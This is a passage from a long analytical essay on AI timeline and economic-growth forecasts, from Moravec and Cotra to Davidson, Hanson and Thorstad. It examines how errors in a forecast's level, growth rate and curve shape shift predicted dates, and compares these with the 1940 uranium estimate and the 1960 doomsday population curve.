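Moravec's largest omission was training. Modern AI systems learn by processing vast amounts of data before anyone uses them, and this takes far more computation than running them. One of Cotra's middle estimates for training was 10³³ operations. The machine Moravec had in mind would need about three trillion years to perform them. Computers would have to double in speed about 42 more times to do the work in one year. At roughly one doubling a year, the pace Moravec's seven years imply, that is a delay of about four decades.

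Cotra's report includes training, but Yudkowsky thought each forecaster in this line had corrected the last one's omission and then assumed that nothing else was missing. He also objected to comparing resources at all. The brain uses about 20 watts of power, and nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. They presumably use computation differently too. "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock", he argued, and people don't notice how bad the comparison is because they are ignorant of both sides.

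Alexander explains this objection with an invented analogy. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he reasons that a ship as large as the Moon could too. He takes the Moon to be 350 km across, which is ten times too small. In 1858 the largest ship is 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years. They need 10.8 more doublings to reach 350 km, so he predicts that spaceflight will begin in 2052.

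The delay rule holds exactly for this forecast. Correcting the Moon's diameter adds 3.3 doublings, or sixty years, and moves the date to about 2112. The scientist could truthfully say that a tenfold error had only delayed his conclusion. But people reached space in 1961, by rocket, in vehicles far smaller than an ocean liner, so the correction made his forecast less accurate.

Computing power is more plausibly relevant to AI than length is to spaceflight. Karnofsky, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as its useful power consumption rose, and if AI had reached insect-like abilities at about the power consumption of an insect. He thought computation came close to meeting similar conditions. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that the computing power devoted to AI had grown far more than human research had, and that many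 new methods appeared only once computers were fast enough to try them. If he is right, knowledge follows computing power closely enough that Moravec's chart accounts for much of what he seemed to have left out.

Evidence from chess supports both sides. With modern methods, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. But the old methods cannot reach modern standards on any affordable computer. Better hardware explains most of the progress in doing what people could already do, though doing more required new ideas.

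Yudkowsky's doubts about the existing method have held up less well than his doubts about the date. He suspected that enlarging the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would bring little beyond a modest improvement. Astral Codex Ten reported that by 2026 progress had come mostly from more computation, as Cotra assumed, with no wholesale change of method. Systems had also begun to use more computation on each answer, which Alexander considered important but too small to count as a wholesale change. Yudkowsky was right, however, that 2050 was probably too late. He had reasoned that either the existing method would succeed early or researchers would find a quicker one.

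### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can calculate when powerful AI will arrive. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, allows that it may arrive but doubts the hypothesis that AI systems will then improve themselves at an accelerating pace until they are far more intelligent than any person, perhaps by two or three orders of magnitude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a model in which their intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months.

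Thorstad gives several reasons to expect such growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put in more money and people. Bottlenecks also limit self-improvement. Even if engineers could make the code that takes nine-tenths of a program's running time arbitrarily fast, the program would become only ten times faster.

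A small decline in returns has a large effect if it continues. An AI system that makes itself 10% better in each round is about a thousand times better after 73 rounds. If each gain is instead only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the system never becomes more than about 2.7 times better than it was at the start, however many rounds it completes. Both forecasts start with the same 10% gain, so measuring the starting rate more accurately would not settle which is right.

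Thorstad found little support for sustained growth in the best-known arguments for it. The philosopher David Chalmers based his argument on the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. That is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom assumed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months while the effort spent on improving them stayed constant, which would mean that progress was getting easier, but the record of chip research shows otherwise.

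Thorstad's weakest point concerns performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. He invited his opponents to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are such a measure, although Lewis would deny that they measure intelligence. They are not enough to support the hypothesis, because developers rapidly increased their budgets to achieve the trend, and the trend shows steady exponential growth over a few years, not acceleration across many orders of magnitude.

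### Uncertainty about the model does not favour an ordinary future

People often conclude that because a forecast is unreliable, nothing much will happen. Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it was new, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that human extinction from AI was one distant possibility among many.

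In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People have no idea what it will do, and that wouldn't reassure them. Past experience settles little about AI, because people can choose the examples that suit them. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests that AI won't, but more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors several times, which suggests that it will. Counting possibilities doesn't help either, because anyone can lower the share of bad ones by inventing more good ones.

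Alexander adds that a person with no information about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This is harder to apply than he suggests. The economy could grow by less than 5% a year, by 5 to 30%, or by more than 30%. A person with no information would have to give each of these a 50% chance, which adds up to 150%. The rule has the same problem that he found in counting possibilities.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about dates. A character in his dialogue insists that anyone who might be wrong about AI arriving soon should move the date later. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who expects AI in 50,000 years. That forecast implies about 99% confidence that AI will not arrive within the next thousand years, which is a bold claim even though the date sounds humble.

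Ord and colleagues show that doubt about an argument should raise an extremely low probability and lower an extremely high one. Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than reported. Doubt should therefore make both a forecaster who is certain of explosive growth and a sceptic who is certain that it won't happen less confident, moving each towards what they would believe without their arguments.

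### A limit on the date without a description of the route

Karnofsky thought that much of Yudkowsky's criticism missed the purpose of Cotra's report. She had written that AI might come from a method quite unlike the one whose cost she estimated. But by the time developers could afford that expensive method, somebody would probably have built AI with it or with a cheaper one. The report could therefore estimate a date by which AI would probably exist without predicting how it would be built.

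The reasoning fails if the method the forecast relies on would never work. Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's route might not lead to human-level AI however much computation developers used. Karnofsky thought that something close to it probably would, given enough computing power and decades of further ideas. He conceded that there was room to disagree, and progress since 2020 has favoured his view.

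Karnofsky also defended Moravec. In 1988 most people thought human-level AI too remote to consider, and Karnofsky judged that a forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive by comparison. By 2026 most guesses ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten, so Moravec may turn out to have been one to three decades early. Yudkowsky would say that a guess can land near the truth by luck. Karnofsky judges a method by whether it beats the alternatives people had at the time, which in this case usually meant ignoring the subject.

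Cotra's model also passed a test that the spaceflight forecast would fail. When John Crox put measured growth rates into an extended version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. The mistake was in the input that Cotra had said she had researched least. As with the cook's misplaced decimal point, the error can be identified, which is a good reason not to apply the full Bayesian penalty. It isn't conclusive, because Crox made the correction when AI was already visibly ahead of schedule.

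### Which forecasts the arguments apply to

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against forecasts that turn a hardware trend into a date for human-level AI, such as Kurzweil's and Moravec's. If they are missing a factor, their allowance of seven or nine years means nothing. Karnofsky defends a weaker claim, that AI of this kind will probably arrive within the century, and his reply does not support any figure for economic growth afterwards.

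METR's forecast is less exposed to this objection because each new AI system can be used to test the trend. The factors it leaves out are those that link performance on the tests to performance in the workplace. A forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks can survive a tenfold error in the starting figure, but the trend alone is not enough to forecast that AI will therefore replace software engineers.

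Thorstad argues against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration, so his argument does not refute 30% growth. It also has limited force against the early part of Hanson's scenario, since an economy that doubled every three months for a year and then stalled would still be sixteen times larger. The Bayesian argument is a stronger objection to Hanson, because he infers the next speed-up from only two earlier ones, and a tenfold miss would suggest that there was no pattern to extend.

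Alexander's reply is effective against people who treat a flawed forecast as evidence for an ordinary future. Economists with independent reasons to expect small effects can answer him better, but their estimates are open to the same criticism. Acemoglu's figure counts savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any gain from faster science. If that gain proves large, his forecast is also missing a factor.

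## Which quantity is wrong: the level, the rate or the shape of the curve

Kurzweil and METR argued that, on a steady exponential trend, a wrong starting figure shifts the date by only a few years. That defence covers an error in the level, but their forecasts also depend on a growth rate and an assumed shape for the curve. An error in either can move the date by decades or mean that the change never happens. People who consider a tenfold error minor and people who consider it fatal to a forecast disagree partly because they are thinking of errors in different quantities.

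### A rate error multiplies the wait

Suppose a quantity multiplies by m every year and must grow by a factor G to reach its threshold. The wait is

t = log G / log m

Suppose a forecast says a quantity will multiply by m each year until it has grown by a factor of G and reached a threshold. If the threshold is k times higher than forecast, the wait is log k / log m years longer, whatever the size of G. If the threshold is right but the quantity multiplies by only n each year, the wait becomes log G / log n years, which is log m / log n times the original wait, so the delay grows with G.

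A quantity that grows tenfold every year takes 12 years to reach a threshold twelve orders of magnitude above its starting level. If the estimated threshold is ten times too low, the wait is 13 years. If the estimated doubling time is ten times too short, the quantity grows by only 26% a year and the wait is 120 years.

### The growth rate in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* shows how a rate error affects a real forecast. Karnofsky explained her method for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Developers train a system by having it attempt a task a huge number of times, so the cost depends on the system's size and the computation each attempt takes. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, because its design might be less efficient. She also allowed for tasks on which a single attempt takes days, weeks or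 months of thought. In 2021, training such a system would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Cotra then projected how quickly computation would become cheaper and how quickly budgets would grow, and estimated when developers could afford the training. She put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

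The method combines an estimate of the requirement with forecasts of growth. Cotra spent most of her time on her six estimates of the requirement, which together span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. She spent relatively little time on the price of computation, developers' willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms. She warned when she published the work, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the particular figures were "very much in flux".

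Forecasters combine these trends into one quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI defines it as the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, each unit of computation counts as three.

Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025, using a review that Crox published in 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The gap between the AI of 2020 and the AI she was forecasting was about twelve orders of magnitude:

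- at 3.6-fold a year, 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years
- at 10.7-fold a year, 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years

| Gap to cross | Wait at 3.6-fold a year | Wait at 10.7-fold a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.8 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 21.6 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 36.0 | 19.4 | 16.5 |

The top row also shows how far a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date, which is between one and two years. Cotra's doubling time was wrong by less than a factor of two, since 3.6-fold annual growth doubles a quantity every 6.5 months and 10.7-fold growth every 3.5 months. That error still moved the date by almost ten years. At the growth rate she expected, she would have had to overestimate the requirement by a factor of more than 300,000 to move the date as far.

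The strangest estimates in Cotra's report had little effect on her forecast. Critics had mocked the one based on the computation in the brains of all animals in evolutionary history, but Astral Codex Ten found that the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out. If Cotra had kept only the most plausible one, based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, her forecast would barely have changed.

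### Why the figure for algorithms was so low

Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, and she left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by 30% a year and which improved by about 200%. If her total growth was 3.6-fold a year, everything other than algorithms must have contributed about 2.8-fold. Correcting only the algorithms gives growth of 8.3-fold a year and a wait of 13.1 years. The algorithm error therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years.

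Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. An older study of six other fields suggested that the computation required there halved every 13 to 36 months.

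| Source | Time for the computation needed to halve | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Older study, as Cotra reported it | 13 to 36 months | 10 to 600 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 180 times |
| Cotra's forecast | 2 to 3 years | 10 to 32 times |
| Later measurements, threefold a year | 7.6 months | 59,000 times |

Cotra chose a slower pace than Hernandez and Brown had found. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, but nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI because nobody had trained one. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. If she had used their 16-month figure unchanged, effective compute would have grown 4.7-fold a year and the wait would have been 18 years. Her slower pace therefore accounts for 3.6 of the 9.9 years.

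Most of the remaining error came from the test, which measured progress in matching a 2012 image recogniser. That task had become easy, and later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements on easy ones. Extending the abilities of the best systems was hard, and there Epoch AI found that developers cut the computation needed to match a given system about threefold each year. Cotra had worried that a narrow test would exaggerate progress, but this one understated it.

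The calculation above shows that the forecast is sensitive to this figure, although *Moore's Law*, which reproduces an essay by Alexander, includes an imaginary reply from Cotra's colleagues that the model "isn't very sensitive" to it. Before the measurements were in, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that Cotra had modelled the improvement of algorithms and the falling price of computation as single fixed values, although both were uncertain. Her forecast therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle of today's estimates.

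Cotra's estimate of the requirement was also flawed. She judged that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays the commenter David Schneider-Joseph's point that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. At Cotra's rate of 30% a year, algorithms improve 190-fold in twenty years. An error of that size would have moved her date by about four years, less than half as much as the growth rate did.

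### From 2053 to 2030

Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model estimated the requirement in the same way but, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also modelled AI systems taking over part of the research that improves AI. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's forecast also had growth speeding up over time. Davidson thought developers would need about 10,000 times more effective compute to go from AI that can do a fifth of human work, measured by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. That would take about seven years if effective compute grew at a steady 3.6-fold a year. Davidson expected it to take about three, according to Astral Codex Ten, because AI would speed up its own development.

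How far a level error moves the forecast date depends on how fast the quantity is growing when it approaches the threshold. Starting in 2020, the formula for steady growth gives about 2042 at Cotra's rate and 2032 at the measured one. Cotra's own date was eleven years later than the first of these, mainly because spending on AI cannot keep outgrowing the economy. Her model and Davidson's therefore both slow the growth down. Davidson capped the share of the world's AI chips used for training, and in that model physical computing power grows by only about 25% a year after 2029. With algorithms improving by 30% a year, effective compute then grows 1.6-fold a year, and a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by nearly five years instead of 1.8.

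According to Astral Codex Ten, the measured growth rates moved Davidson's date to 2030. Crox's review attributes only about half of that shift to them, because he also changed the requirement.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Date when AI can do all work |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for a slowdown in spending and averaged a fast, a central and a slow scenario, which gave 2030. His comparison uses slightly different growth rates, 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years at the first rate and 11 years at the second, so the rate error looks even larger.

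The lower requirement was a correction to the level, and it moved the date further than the change in growth rates did, but it was a correction by a factor of 5,000. Crox estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which would put them much closer to doing all of them than Davidson had assumed. Crox called the lower requirement the more debatable of the two changes, since nobody had measured that share well. An error of three or four orders of magnitude in the requirement can matter as much as a modest error in the rate, but an error of one order of magnitude does not.

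### A small change that removes steady growth

The waiting-time formula assumes that growth has a steady rate. In some economic models, whether it does depends on the exact value of one parameter. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, described an economy in which machines can either help workers or replace them. In one version, people get better at making things, and computers get cheaper, as experience accumulates. Steady growth is then

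g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Here n is the population growth rate. The weights α, γ and β measure how much output depends on human labour, computers and all other capital, respectively. The parameters φ and ψ describe learning from experience, φ for technology in general and ψ for the price of computers. Hanson set n at 1.5%, β at 0.5, φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89. When computers take over some human jobs, part of α moves to γ.

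| Weight of human labour (α) | Weight of computers (γ) | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.020 | 0.0038 | 0.0882 | Output doubles every 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 0.0036 | 0.0064 | Output doubles in a little over a year |
| 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.0036 | −0.0027 | No steady growth |

Hanson gives a doubling time of 13 months for the middle row; the rounded parameters shown here give about 15. In the last row, growth speeds up without limit.

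The numerator hardly changes. The denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and the formula multiplies any change in γ by about nine before subtracting it. The denominator reaches zero when α is 0.2403, so if an economist thinks α is 0.25, an error of a factor of 1.04 is enough to turn an ordinary economy into an exploding one. Nobody can measure the weight of labour that precisely, so this version can't support a claim about surviving a tenfold error in either direction.

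Hanson also worked out a more cautious version, in which technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people do. There the same change in α shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14. The result is dramatic only if machines replace workers entirely, in which case output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs that only humans can do, so that α falls to 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time is 27 months. If the 45% were ten times too high, growth would be 4.5% a year, about what the model gives without intelligent machines.

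Hanson preferred the cautious version because he didn't want readers to suspect that a peculiar feature of the model had produced his results. But he chose the parameters so that both versions reproduce today's 16-year doubling time, so the present growth rate cannot show which version is right.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The choice between these versions depends largely on how strongly growth feeds back into research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured part of this in a 2020 paper, which the Foundation for American Innovation quotes. They found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, drew the same lesson from the past 80 years, when the number of researchers grew exponentially but growth in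 income per person stayed constant. Davidson concluded that stagnation is also highly plausible.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what this implies if machines do the research. Let q be the number of times productivity doubles when research effort doubles. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate is about one third. Suppose that higher productivity allows people to build proportionally more research machines. One doubling of research effort then raises productivity by q doublings, which adds q doublings of research effort, which raises productivity by a further q², and so on:

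q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q)

When q is one third, the sum is one half. Automating research alone would then raise long-run productivity growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, which is too small an increase to call an explosion. If q is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and growth keeps accelerating.

Estimates of q lie on both sides of 1:

- about 1/3 for the whole economy;
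- about 3/5 after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers as the profession grew, a problem that copies of the best AI system would not have;
- more than 1 for AI software, where the computation needed for a given ability has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers has grown more slowly;
- about 5 for computer chips, if other industries' discoveries did not help.

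The figure for chips is consistent with the finding, which Thorstad uses, that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, because both come from the same history. Over those 43 years, companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold, which is 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled every two years or so, which is about 21 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, even though each researcher contributed a smaller percentage gain than before. Falling research productivity shows that growth takes more and more research effort, but it does not by itself show that growth would slow if machines could supply that effort.

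If machines also do the work of production, growth can accelerate at a lower q. The condition becomes

q > 1 − α

where α now measures the returns to adding capital. With q at 0.32, growth accelerates whenever α is above 0.68, which is how Erdil and Besiroglu answered the objection that explosive growth needs α to be exactly 1 or more. Foundation for American Innovation replies that a figure measured with human researchers would not hold for an almost unlimited supply of artificial ones, and that q would probably drift towards zero. If it did, α would have to be at least 1 after all. No data exist on research by so many machines, so the measurements cannot settle the point.

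Machines could increase research effort much faster than people have. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled every ten months, whereas Bloom and colleagues say research effort must double every 13 years. If the brain does ten times more calculations than estimated, the chips would reach 10 million researchers less than three years later.

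More researchers may not mean faster research, because some experiments must be done in sequence and some discoveries come only from using a technology in practice. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) represent these doubts in their model with separate parameters for the return to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and how quickly extra researchers working in parallel become less useful.

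### Bottlenecks and the share that machines cannot do

A slow step can limit the result however fast everything else becomes. In Barak's essay for Windows on Theory, a simplified version of a model by the economist B. Jones makes this precise. If machines can't do a share r of the tasks, and do the rest s times faster than people, productivity rises by a factor of

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

The result cannot exceed 1/r, however large s is. The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's example of a program that engineers can only partly speed up.

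| Share not automated (r) | Speed-up of 10 on the rest | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Suppose a forecaster expects machines to do 90% of tasks a hundred times faster, which would make productivity 9.2 times higher. If the tasks are really done 1,000 times faster, productivity rises to 9.9 times its original level, and if they are done only 10 times faster, it still rises to 5.3 times. A tenfold error in the unautomated share matters more. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, productivity rises to 50 times its original level, and if it is 100%, productivity doesn't improve.

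An error in the speed-up, s, matters little only while r, the share of tasks machines don't do, is much larger than (1 − r)/s. Once machines do 99% of tasks, correcting a tenfold overestimate of s lowers the gain from 50 to 9.2. A forecast that is insensitive to s early in automation can therefore become very sensitive to it later.

Barak uses the same reasoning to explain why the economy has grown by only 2 or 3% a year while computers improved by about 40% a year. Computers became far more productive, but people still had to do the remaining work. If an industry makes up a share x of the economy, automating all of it multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − x). Full automation of software, which Barak puts at about 2% of the economy, would raise output by about 2% in total. Cognitive work is at least 30% of the economy, and automating all of it over a decade would add about 3.5% a year, though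 faster science could add more.

The date of a large change then depends on how r falls. Barak considers a case where the share of tasks still left to people halves every six months, the same pace at which he assumes time horizons double. AI would then go from doing half of the tasks in an industry to 97% in two years. He calls this assumption extremely aggressive. Over the past 80 years, automation has advanced slowly and roughly in a straight line. At two percentage points a year, the same increase would take more than 23 years. An error about the shape of the curve can therefore shift the date by more than 20 years, even if the estimate of how much work machines do today is correct.

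Land and raw materials can also limit growth. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, machines can do all the work but the amount of land is fixed. Long-run growth is the rate of technical progress divided by land's share of output. If technology improves by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, which is above their estimate for natural resources today, output grows by 20% a year. If the share is ten times larger, at 50%, output grows by only 2% a year.

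That model treats land's share as constant. If nothing can substitute for land, its share rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this limit to matter soon, because people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

### Growth that levels off

A distant limit on growth barely affects the data until the quantity gets close to it. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year at first, but can never exceed 1,000.

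| Threshold | Wait if growth stays steady | Wait if growth levels off at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 500 | 9.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 900 | 9.8 years | 13.1 years |
| 5,000 | 12.3 years | Never |

When the steady curve reaches 50, the levelling curve is only about 5% below it, too small a difference to detect in quantities that researchers measure to within a factor of two. If the threshold is 500 instead of 50, the change arrives 3.3 years later on the steady curve and 4.2 years later on the levelling curve. If the threshold is 5,000 instead of 500, the change arrives another 3.3 years later on the steady curve but never arrives on the levelling curve, which levels off below 5,000.

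The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to raise growth through a series of curves that each level off. A pizzeria can invest its earnings in making pizza more cheaply, but eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, which need new ideas of their own. Growth would speed up dramatically for a time but fall well short of a sustained 30% a year. The article also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. The two patterns are hard to tell apart at first. Output that gains 2% of its original size every year reaches 1.20 times that size after ten years, against 1.22 times with 2% compound growth. After a century, the figures are 3 and 7.2.

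The blogger Nostalgebraist raised an objection of this kind to Cotra's model, arguing that it did little more than assume that Moore's law would continue, since enough computing power will eventually meet any requirement. Astral Codex Ten replied that the assumption made little difference, because AI now seems likely to arrive before chips stop improving. But chips are only one of the limits. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had said in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain the rate at which they were scaling up the training of reasoning models.

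Crox thought developers could keep increasing their training computation at the current pace until about 2030, after which the next generation of data centres would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars. With the lower requirement, he put the remaining gap at about 5.3 orders of magnitude in 2024. At 12-fold growth a year, developers would close it in about five years, just before the expected slowdown. With Davidson's original requirement, the gap would have been nine orders of magnitude, and developers would have closed it in about 2033, after growth had slowed. Each further tenfold error in the requirement would then delay that date by several years instead of one.

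## How earlier forecasts with large numerical errors turned out

Some older forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and enough time has passed to see whether their conclusions held anyway. The size of the error was a poor guide to whether they did. The conclusion of the forecast with the least accurate figure was correct, while the curve that fit its data most closely produced an absurd forecast.

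### The uranium estimate of 1940

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need. Peierls had published a formula for the amount the year before, but had put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, their guesses for these quantities gave about 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, so the estimate was about 77 times too low.

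Frisch and Peierls judged that an aircraft could carry a uranium bomb. A bomber of the time could lift more than a tonne. Their estimate of 600 grams of uranium was about 1,700 times lighter than that, and the corrected figure of 46 kilograms is still about 22 times lighter. The whole bomb would weigh much more than its uranium, but the correction added only about 45 kilograms to the load.

The MAUD Committee, which the British set up in spring 1940 to study the idea, raised the estimate of the amount needed from 600 grams to ten kilograms, 17 times the first figure but still less than a quarter of the true value. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the committee still expected existing aircraft to carry the bomb, and thought it could be ready in about two years. A draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, in July 1941,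 days after a report by American scientists had disappointed him. British and American officials therefore saw that the conclusion still held after this correction before they acted on it.

The other conclusions were more sensitive to the error. Producing the uranium meant separating 77 times as much of it as Frisch and Peierls had supposed, so a plant built for their figure would have been far too small. The first test also came later than forecast, in July 1945, four years after the MAUD draft instead of two.

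Frisch and Peierls succeeded because their method was sound and one set of inputs was poor, so better measurements could replace those inputs without changing the rest of the reasoning. They were also lucky that their margin was large enough, since in 1940 they had no way to know that their error was a factor of 77 and not 10,000.

### A population curve that reached infinity

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in Science that gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the world's population would approach infinity.

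Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might deal better with hunger and disease, and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

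N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the time left before 2026.87 halves. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 8, with infinitely many doublings before the 67 years ran out.

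The 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted historical estimates of world population to a formula that reaches infinity at 2026.87. If those estimates had been ten times too high at every point, correcting them would have made the formula's numerator ten times smaller and left the date unchanged. The paper calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It gave an uncertainty of five and a half years either way and noted that it was extending the record by only 4%.

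*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* extended its population curve by only four per cent in years, but by far more in doublings. On that curve, the population had doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958. The paper said people would be "squeezed to death", which might mean one person on every square metre of land, a density that would have taken almost sixteen more doublings to reach. DeGeurin reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that there are now about 8.3 billion people. That is about 16,000 square metres of land per person.

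| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 42% |

#### Thirty years of success

Demographers disliked the paper. Harold Dorn, one of them, wrote two years later that it would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Others objected, correctly, that a population cannot double in less time than a baby takes to develop, but the curve did not imply doubling that fast until the spring of 2025.

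For about three decades the curve was more accurate than its critics. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) covers an October 2026 essay in Science by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the curve was consistently more accurate than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were too low. Umpleby titled a 1987 article in Science "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the curve at the halfway point in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the start of its lag to about 1993. The difference between these two dates is within the accuracy of a world census.

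The curve's assumption that the growth rate would keep rising had failed long before that. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and has slowed since. The curve's growth rate in 1963 was only 1.6%, so the actual population moved ahead of the curve, which did not catch up until the 1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was still working for thirty years after growth began to slow.

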